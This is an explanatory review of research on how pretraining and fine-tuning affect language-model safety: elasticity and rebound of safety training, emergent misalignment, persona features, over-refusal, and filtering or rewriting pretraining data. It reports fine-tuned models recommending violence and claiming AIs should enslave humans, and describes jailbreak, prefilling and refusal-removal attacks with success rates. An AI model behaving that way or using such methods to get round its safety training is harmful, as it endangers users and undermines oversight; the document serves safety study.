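Removing safety training also leaves the training to follow instructions in place. A chat model that no longer refuses is therefore probably less like a base model than like the LLaMA model trained only on everyday instructions, which mostly gave unsafe replies to malicious instructions.

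Refusal is also only one part of harmlessness. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) examined chat models fine-tuned to stop refusing. These models complied with harmful requests but didn't start giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. Their remaining harmlessness could come from pretraining or from the rest of post-training, and a refusal rate doesn't measure it.

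Removal experiments support the narrower conclusion that pretraining doesn't give ordinary chat models refusals that survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, that may be the more important fact.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a little fine-tuning can undo so much safety training because a fine-tuned model tends to revert to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. They model training as data compression.

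A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by assigning short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones:

bits needed for a text = Σ −log₂ P(next token | text so far)

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Pretraining minimises the sum of these bits, so a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better.

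Ji and colleagues then consider a single model that compresses several datasets together. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible continuations, and assume that a model of limited size can learn only the top layers of the tree. In the combined tree, the probability of each branch is an average weighted by the size of the datasets. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the compression of D₂ changes faster than the compression of D₁, by a factor proportional to |D₁| / |D₂|. In other words:

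change in compression of a dataset ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker spring stretches further.

An invented example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the pretraining data contains 1,000 replies to some request, half of them refusals, and the alignment data contains ten replies, all refusals. A model that compresses the combined data as well as possible will refuse with a probability of 510/1,010, or 50.5%. Adding one reply that complies lowers this to 50.4%. Encoding each alignment reply then takes about 0.0014 more bits, while the average for a pretraining reply changes by about 0.000014 bits, roughly a hundredth as much. The pretraining change is smaller because the combined probabilities already fitted that larger set almost perfectly, so a small shift makes little difference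 to it.

The example also shows a weakness in the theory. The example's model refuses only 50.5% of the time after alignment, while real chat models refuse nearly all such requests. The theorem assumes the model trained on all three datasets at once, but developers train on alignment data last, which gives that data far more influence than its size would suggest. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

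#### Resistance and rebound

Two predictions of elasticity don't depend on the details of the theorem. The first, *resistance*, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. The second, *rebound*, is that the further alignment has moved a model from that behaviour, the faster the model returns to it when later training pushes the other way.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected replies from each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' replies, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier version's replies are easier to predict,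 whichever model trains on them.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe replies started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. In every case safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the models having come close to their pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when they reversed the order. Elasticity, the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, is therefore not specific to harmful behaviour.

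Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost safety faster at first and then more slowly. Ji and colleagues also found that rebound increased with the amount of pretraining when they tested successive versions of TinyLlama, a small open model. They also tested a 72-billion-parameter model, but only on film reviews and only to confirm that the effect exists at that size.

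A simpler possible explanation for the trend with size is that larger models learn more from each example. In Canale's experiments, larger Qwen models needed fewer examples to correct undesirable answers, so they may just be quicker to train in either direction. This would produce a faster initial decline even if larger models had no special tendency to return to their pretrained behavior.

### Newer tests of elasticity

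Bach and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data moves it back toward its pretrained state. They sorted the examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly an example pushes the model's parameters to change, and trained models on 3,000 examples with large gradients, 3,000 with medium ones, or 3,000 chosen at random. The table shows how far each model's predictions are from those of the pretrained model and the original chat model, with zero meaning identical predictions.

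| Model | Examples used | Attack success rate | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

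The less safe models were consistently closer to the pretrained model, as elasticity predicts. But even the least safe Llama model was still much closer to the chat model it started from than to the pretrained model. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where a chat model would normally write more. Some of the movement toward the pretrained model may therefore reflect a change in style instead of a return to older norms about harm.

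Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a theory that takes the order of training into account. Let a be the current probability that the model gives an aligned reply. In the simplest version of their formula, one step of fine-tuning changes a as follows:

change in a ∝ a(1 − a) × (rebound + drive)

rebound = −a × Σ p₊(i)² + (1 − a) × Σ p₋(i)²

Here p₊(i) is the probability that token i comes next, given that the reply will be aligned, and p₋(i) is the same probability for replies that won't be. The drive depends on the new training data. The sums measure how concentrated the replies are on a few next tokens. If every aligned reply has the same next token, the first sum is 1, and if they are spread evenly over ten tokens, it is 0.1.

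Suppose a model gives aligned replies 90% of the time and its other replies are spread evenly over ten tokens. If all the aligned replies open with the same standard refusal, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they are split equally among ten openings, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about a tenth as strong. A model that has learned one stock refusal should therefore lose it more easily than one that declines in many different ways.

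Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with four sets of safety examples, ranging from a single fixed template to deliberately varied styles. Models trained on the more uniform sets started out equally safe but lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training used only everyday instructions. The results match the theory's predictions, but Huang and colleagues can't measure the two forces directly in models of this size.

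They also found that rebound works in both directions. Models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour lost most of it after a few steps of training on benign replies. This suggests that models tend to return to their earlier behaviour, whether better or worse.

Huang and colleagues also gave models different amounts of safety training, reversed it until each model's safety score was close to that of the pretrained model, and then trained them on the safety examples again. The models that had originally received more safety training relearned it faster, so a model can be as unsafe as it was before safety training and still retain some effect of it. Misalignment also left an effect, since models that had recovered from broad misalignment returned to it after little further training. These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, and Huang and colleagues don't know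 whether the theory applies to training at industrial scale.

### Emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuning changes a model's behavior far beyond the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning to the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model recommended violence, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. These rates depend heavily on the questions, and Nadaf points out that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

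The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, but they behaved harmfully in other ways. Betley and colleagues compared them with models that had stopped refusing but otherwise behaved normally. A model can evidently lose either its tendency to refuse or its broader tendency to behave harmlessly without losing the other.

The apparent intention behind the code also mattered. Training GPT-4o on the same answers did not make it broadly misaligned when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for a purpose such as teaching. This fits the persona selection model, because someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes them for a class. Nadaf did not find this contrast in the behaviour of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the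 educational examples and 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the original ones.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to see whether emergent misalignment depends on post-training. The model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside the code of a small web application. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers even more often than the post-trained version did, while training on secure code had no such effect. The exact rates are uncertain because some answers count as both insecure code and misalignment, such as a script that makes a web page display "join my cult". Still, the result suggests that narrow fine-tuning can bring out harmful behavior in a model that has had no post-training.

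Fine-tuning seems to do more than uncover the base model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared seven misaligned Qwen models with their pretrained versions on 320 questions about harm. Harmlessness scores differed significantly in all seven cases, and the average correlation across questions was only 0.30, so the pretrained scores account for about 9% of the variation. Even this weak correlation could arise because some questions draw harmful answers from any model. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing that with a pretrained model from another family.

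### Where the harmful characters come from

The most direct evidence that emergent misalignment draws on pretraining comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study of GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", pushed the original chat model towards misalignment more strongly than any other. In pretraining text, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations with users, it responded strongly to jailbreaks meant to change the assistant's persona. The researchers had trained the autoencoder on the base model, so GPT-4o must have learned this feature before post-training.

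Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same replies twice, once describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and extracted the difference in the model's activations. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine, overlapped far more than chance would predict. This suggests that the subjects share a small subspace that represents what kind of person is speaking.

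Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, which made 27.7% of its answers broadly misaligned. When Nadaf blocked the subspace throughout the fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Strengthening the subspace in the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned, so the subspace existed before the harmful training.

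The subspace comes from a chat model, so it could have formed in post-training. Blocking it also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the subject it was being trained on, so blocking may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character.

### From features back to web pages

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such features to particular kinds of text. They fine-tuned four chat models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those related to refusal and to being an assistant.

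They then strengthened features one at a time in the original models. About a fifth of the 126 selected features produced misaligned answers, while randomly chosen features almost never did. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" character. Strengthening it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most effective fine-tuning. The best features in the other three models reached only 16% to 35%. In a Llama model that was already misaligned, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role instead lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%.

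To see what the harmful features represent, Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents from the Olmo 3 training data. The documents that activated these features most strongly included fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This doesn't prove that the models learned the features from such pages. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the Olmo data is only a stand-in. A document can also activate a feature without helping to create it.

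If misaligned answers come from villains on web pages, training on those pages might produce more of them. Vetter and colleagues tested this by training three of the models with the human-written documents, lightly cleaned up, as the assistant's replies. They also trained the two Gemma models on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents. The table shows the highest rate of misaligned answers in each case, with the share of incoherent answers from the same run in brackets. A dash means the main results give no figure.

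| Model | Strongest single feature | Fine-tuning on harmful advice | Human-written documents | Synthetic questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 35% | 4.6% (32%) | 10.4% (10%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35% | 28% | 3.3% (40%) | 10.8% (5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 27% | 1.7% (59%) | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16% | 27% | – | – |

The human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. The synthetic versions produced some misalignment, more than synthetic text based on random documents, for which misalignment reached 4.0% in Gemma 3. So the subject matter has an effect, but so does either the question-and-answer format or something about model-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than teaching the model a new one. A story about a villain doesn't do that, because it doesn't indicate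 that the assistant is the villain.

Human-written text may cause misalignment more readily when it already consists of answers to questions. Zhang and colleagues report broad misalignment in models trained on answers people had posted to chemistry questions online. But the most upvoted answers also caused it, though less than the most downvoted ones, and good chemistry answers don't suggest a malicious author. General damage to earlier training might explain this better than a change of character. Betley and colleagues note that in another study, misalignment from incorrect human-written data was closely tied to incoherence, which also points to general damage.

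### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the mechanisms a model uses to portray characters and tell them apart. On this account, a misaligned model may have lost some of its ability to keep any character consistent, rather than switched from a good character to a bad one. Ideas such as "assistant", "helpful" and "harmful" may then become less distinct in the model.

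In one study, four chat models filled in a questionnaire about moral values in 100 different roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every question ten times per role on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the two extremes 19% of the time before it was trained on insecure code and 73% of the time afterwards. Its answers in a given role also became less stable. It still made no mistakes in a simple task with the same answer format, so these changes were not due to a loss of its ability to follow instructions.

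However, training on secure code caused some of the same damage. GPT-4o's share of extreme answers rose to 48%, and a measure of stability fell by an average of 60% across the four models, compared with 75% after insecure code. Much of the change therefore comes from fine-tuning on code in general. Evidence from inside the models is also modest. Costa and Vicente measured how many directions in one model's activations the different roles use. At the last layer, the number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code, but across all layers the average difference from the secure version was only about half a percentage point.

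When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play a toxic person, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, answering without a role, gave high ratings to nearly everything. This difference is their best argument against a simple change of character, though a toxic character might also lie in its answers.

Collapse is a weaker explanation for the results of experiments that strengthen a single feature or subspace. These interventions don't change the model's parameters, and they produce coherent answers with a recognisable character, such as a self-described "harmful assistant" who proposes cruel plans. The two accounts are compatible, as Costa and Vicente say. Harmful fine-tuning could shift the Assistant towards a darker character and also make all characters cruder.

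Pretraining teaches a model to portray harmful characters as well as harmless ones, whichever account explains more of emergent misalignment. The toxic persona was present in the GPT-4o base model, and the evil direction in Olmo 3's activations also formed during pretraining. Post-training makes the model usually respond as the assistant, but later training can still bring out the harmful characters.

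## Filtering and rewriting harmful text in pretraining data

If a model learns to portray villains from web pages, developers can try removing harmful text from its training data. They can also add text in which someone declines to do harm or explains what is wrong with it. Studies often do both at once, although the two changes have quite different effects.

An early approach was to keep the harmful text and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored training text by how well it matched human preferences and trained models on the text with markers for its scores. These models still learn what offensive text looks like, but users can prompt them with a marker to get inoffensive text. At around 100 million parameters, they wrote less toxic text than models fine-tuned after ordinary pretraining.

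*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined labels with filtering, rewriting and new text to produce SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

### Making SafeLM's training text

Maini and colleagues first scored web pages for harm in two ways. They had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained a small classifier on its ratings. They also had a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, score pages by the same instructions, and kept the higher of the two scores. Using the higher score catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. Automated scorers can make odd mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers tried and found too strict, cited self-harm and radiation when it gave a 4 to an article that opens with a joke about the sun and describes a student's robotic sunglasses.

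Pages with a score of 0 stayed as they were. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the harm. One original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and had to do with racism. The rewritten pages imitate many formats, from podcasts to classroom lectures, and total about 100 billion tokens.

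The researchers converted pages with a score of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines and explains why. For variety, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with people's names or with roles such as student and teacher. They then had Llama turn the dialogues into "moral education" texts, which teach the same lessons in the style of an educational website.

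The last ingredient resembles Korbak and colleagues' labels. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful passages, so that it made up about 5% of each passage. The model learns to predict the tag near harmful text, and a decoding method called SafeBeam uses these predictions to choose what the model writes. At each step, SafeBeam computes how likely the tag is to come next after each of several possible continuations. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most probable of the remaining continuations.

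### The fall from 38.8% to 8.4%

Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model pretrained on the unmodified text. Both models then received almost the same post-training, which included safety examples. The table shows the attack success rate at three points. The base models had to continue the beginning of a harmful text, while the later versions were given harmful requests.

| Model | After pretraining | After post-training | After further training on maths |
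|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4% (the paper also gives the final figure as 8.3%), comes from the last column, which covers models after benign fine-tuning had weakened their safety training. The result also includes the effect of SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, the rate falls only to 23.0%, about half of the improvement.

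SafeBeam's contribution still depends on pretraining, because the model must first learn what the tag means. When the researchers introduced the tag only in post-training, the rate after maths training was about 30%, compared with about 8% when they introduced it in pretraining.

The middle column shows the redundancy problem described in the first section. Post-training alone reduced attack success to 1.6%, so safety pretraining had little room to improve on it. Someone who tested only the finished assistants would conclude that the pretraining text made no difference, even though it made a large difference to the base models.

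### What each ingredient contributed

To find out which changes to the text mattered, Maini and colleagues trained models on text with progressively more of these changes, but without the warning tags. They again measured attack success after maths training. The benchmark scores, from *Safety Pretraining*, are averages over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Benchmark average |
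|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% |

Removing harmful pages alone made the model less safe by five percentage points. The three text additions then lowered attack success by almost 21 points, with little effect on general ability.

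Moral education brought the smallest gain of the three steps, although the paper says it brought the largest. The chart shows a drop of 2.1 points for moral education, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals. The accompanying text gives the final rate as 20.0% instead of 23.0%, but the ranking is the same with that figure. Moral education might have done more if the researchers had added it first, since the refusal dialogues cover the same harmful subjects.

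These results are also weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining than they may seem. Developers normally use refusal dialogues in post-training, so adding them to pretraining mainly changes when and how often the model trains on them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which wrote the moral education texts, had already been through Meta's safety training. SafeLM probably learned some of its norms indirectly from that training, much as newer base models may learn to refuse from chatbot replies on the web.

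### Refusals of harmless requests

Maini and colleagues are inconsistent about whether SafeLM refuses too much. In their introduction, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but in their test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, SafeLM was, if anything, more helpful than the ordinary model.

*Beyond Safe Data* found a clearer drop in helpfulness on everyday requests. SafeLM helped with 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model of the same size. On a test of following precise instructions, such as avoiding commas, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the ordinary model 27.4%. The paper attributes both of SafeLM's lower scores to over-refusal.

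That explanation may be too simple, because the two models had different post-training data, and SafeLM's may have taught it less about following precise instructions. SafeLM also did better on another measure, in which a judge preferred its answers to reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary model. SafeLM had trained on six times as much pretraining text, which could explain why its answers were better when it did answer.

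A later attempt to reuse SafeLM also suggests that making pretraining data safer can reduce a model's usefulness. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes training an ordinary model to imitate SafeLM's safe behaviour, and reports that the resulting model was substantially more useful than SafeLM.

### When to add the new text

Maini and colleagues used the modified text from the beginning of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding it later would work better. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, adding the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training and using only safe pages until then. A fourth model, which they call the 100% setting, trained only on safe pages. They ran versions with and without the warning tags.

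With ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe, and the models that received the new text after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. With SafeBeam, introducing the new text from the start of training worked best. The 20% and 60% models also resisted automatically optimised jailbreaks better with SafeBeam, but with ordinary decoding the timing made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted these attacks.

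Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, because very early safety training might teach it crude rules instead of real understanding. But SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which more practice would strengthen. They didn't test either explanation. Models that started earlier also saw more of the new text, so timing and quantity changed together. But quantity alone can't explain the results under ordinary decoding, because the model with the most new text wasn't the safest.

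Under ordinary decoding, models trained on the new text early in training complied with slightly more everyday requests. With SafeBeam, they refused somewhat more, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful.

The experiment shows that training on safe pages alone is worse than training on safe pages plus text about good conduct. It can't show whether removing harmful text is worse than leaving it in, because none of the four models was trained on unfiltered web text. The main evidence on that question from these two studies is the five-point difference in Maini and colleagues' table.

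### Can a model recognise harm it has never seen?

Maini and colleagues attribute that difference to the fact that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. If they are right, filtering would weaken a model's ability to recognize harmful content, and post-training would then have less to connect refusals to.

Sam and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe from harmful web text using only the activations in their models' last layer. The earlier a model had received the new text, the better the probe separated the two. The effect was slight without warning tags and much stronger with them.

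The stronger effect with tags is less surprising given that those models were trained to predict which passages a safety scorer would flag, and the probe's labels come from a similar scorer. The small effect without tags is the fairer test of whether seeing discussions of harm helps a model recognise it. The models that separated harmful from harmless text most clearly were not the safest under ordinary decoding. As in the chat models discussed earlier, a network can represent harm well without using that representation to avoid harmful output.

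Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer a more detailed account of what filtering might do to a network. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap as follows:

entanglement of a concept = largest |cosine similarity| with any other concept's direction

Suppose the direction for toxicity has a similarity of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless subject. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from that subject, so suppressing toxicity will damage the model's ability to discuss the subject. If the similarity were 0.1, there would be little damage.

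In a toy model with twelve concepts and only four dimensions, Li and colleagues varied how often one group of concepts appeared in the training data. When those concepts were rare, they were more entangled than the others. As they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the average. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on carefully cleaned text will separate it poorly from other concepts.

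#### Adding 4chan to clean text

To test this on language, Li and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models with the Olmo architecture on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

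The models with more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic language. Linear probes on the 25% model were also more accurate than those on the clean model. The difference was only about one percentage point on average, but the 25% model had more attention heads (small components within each layer) that identified toxicity especially well. These are the heads that matter for steering, which shifts activations away from toxicity while the model writes.

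The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts for the model to continue, and an automated tool rates the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so an increase means its general abilities have been damaged.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
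|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the model trained on clean data. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data. At higher shares, toxicity rose but stayed below the clean model's.

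The benefit depends on the treatment. It is only about two points with SFT but large with DPO. Strong steering nearly eliminates toxicity in the 4chan model but damages its predictions much more than the clean model's. It is fairer to compare settings that do similar damage, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (loss of 2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

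These experiments measure offensive language, but a model can help with a crime without using any. The study's closest test of harmful requests used optimised jailbreaks. Under strong steering, 46% of the attacks succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, that is a difference of 15 successful attacks, which could easily be due to chance. Without steering, about 80% succeeded on both models.

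Li and colleagues' results fit the pattern in SafeLM's ablation, where filtering also made a model worse after later training. But they tested raw insults from 4chan, while SafeLM's developers added careful explanations of harm. Both kinds of text could help a model recognise harm, but only the explanations also show it how to respond. A developer who accepts Li and colleagues' theory might therefore use rewritten pages instead of 4chan text to teach the same concept without making the base model more toxic, although neither study compares the two directly.

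### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Filtering may also fail because a model can work out what the filter removed. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this with an invented world of drugs and their effects. In this world, saying that drug B leads to heart failure is acceptable because a patient may need to know, but answering someone who asks which drug would cause heart failure in another person is harmful.

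The researchers trained small models (135 million parameters) on different versions of the pretraining text, then taught them to refuse harmful questions. All of the models refused direct requests. But when the researchers supplied the start of the reply, a model whose pretraining text contained no harmful answers still gave the correct harmful answer in up to 30.6% of cases. It had learned the side effects of each drug and, from harmless examples, how to reason from an effect back to a drug.

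Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings worked even less well, with 43.0% of attacks succeeding. This seems to conflict with SafeLM's ablation, where rewriting helped. The results likely differ because a warning still contains the harmful fact. The invented world tests whether an attacker can extract a specific fact, while SafeLM's tests depend more on whether the model complies with harmful requests.

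Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome brought attack success close to zero, but the model also lost information about side effects, and its accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge more selectively is a separate question from whether filtering improves a model's conduct.

### Regular safety reflections

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes safety reflection pretraining, a different way to add text. The researchers split each document into segments of about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to label each one. They inserted the label, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm, after the segment. The document ends after an "Unsafe" label, so the model also learns to stop there.

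They designed this partly to address what they see as faults in SafeLM. Its warning tags appear at random places, so a tag may come before the harmful words it refers to. The model can learn that a passage contains something harmful, but not how to judge what it has just written. The tags are also much less effective without SafeBeam. In the researchers' own tests, SafeLM still produced harmful text when they wrote the start of its reply or added an optimised jailbreak to the prompt.

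On the test of harmful text completions, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model pretrained on 100 billion ordinary tokens had an attack success rate of 9.89%. The rate was 2.92% with safety reflections, and 1.01% when the reflections also included a short hint about how one segment leads to the next. The test set comes from Maini and colleagues, whose ordinary base model scored 44.1%. Two ordinary models of the same size can evidently differ more than the methods do, perhaps because of the training text or how the researchers judged the replies, so the 1.01% doesn't show that reflections work better than SafeLM's methods.

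In the invented world of drugs, reflections reduced successful attacks to 7.6% without lowering accuracy on legitimate questions. Frequent reflections also seem to work better than rare ones. In smaller models trained on real text, attacks that supplied the start of the model's reply succeeded 21% of the time with a reflection every 100 words and 33% with one every 1,000, although the highest rate, 39%, came with one every 300.

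The most informative experiment on how much each training stage contributes to harmlessness varied where the reflections appeared. The table shows how often the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer when the researchers supplied the first 20 characters of the answer.

| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in post-training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
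| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Including reflections only in pretraining made no difference to the finished assistant. Ordinary post-training contains no reflections, and the model apparently stopped producing them. When post-training did include reflections, also having them in pretraining more than halved the remaining attack success rate. The benefit of this pretraining text therefore depended on including reflections in post-training, whereas with SafeLM, good post-training temporarily hid the benefit.

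Pretraining on reflections seems to improve the model's judgement in particular. A model that learned reflections only in post-training recognised 80% of unsafe replies, while one that learned them in both stages recognised 91%, with a few more false alarms. The verdicts in the training text come from a classifier built for safety work, so again, pretraining on ordinary web pages wouldn't provide this benefit.

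### What one developer filters

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety work at a much larger scale. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. For safety, Reflection AI removed duplicate text to reduce memorisation, removed or redacted personal data, and filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content. It plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm. The rest of the safety work it describes took place in post-training, with no rewritten pages or refusal dialogues in pretraining.

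Most of Beam's filtering removed duplicates and low-quality pages rather than targeting harmful text. It reduced the English web text from about 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. This may have removed a good deal of harmful text too, since Sam and colleagues note that selecting for educational content tends to lower toxicity. A developer can therefore unintentionally change how much harmful text a model is trained on.

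The finished Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but these rates don't show how much the filtering contributed. That is also hard to estimate from the experiments with altered text, because the largest model in them had 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Beam's size.

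## Changing what pretraining text says about AI systems

Web text contains a lot about AI, including novels in which a computer turns on its crew and essays by researchers on how future models might deceive their developers. A language model trained on this text learns how AIs tend to behave in it. When a prompt identifies the model as an AI, the model may predict that it will behave the same way.

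Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, warned that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about powerful models with bad goals could make it more likely to adopt such goals. Alexander Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, told the news site Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical" (*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*).

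The hypothesis applies the persona selection model to a single character, the AI. One can write it as a sum over the kinds of AI that appear in the training text:

P(misaligned action | "You are an AI") = Σ P(kind of AI | "You are an AI") × P(misaligned action | kind of AI)

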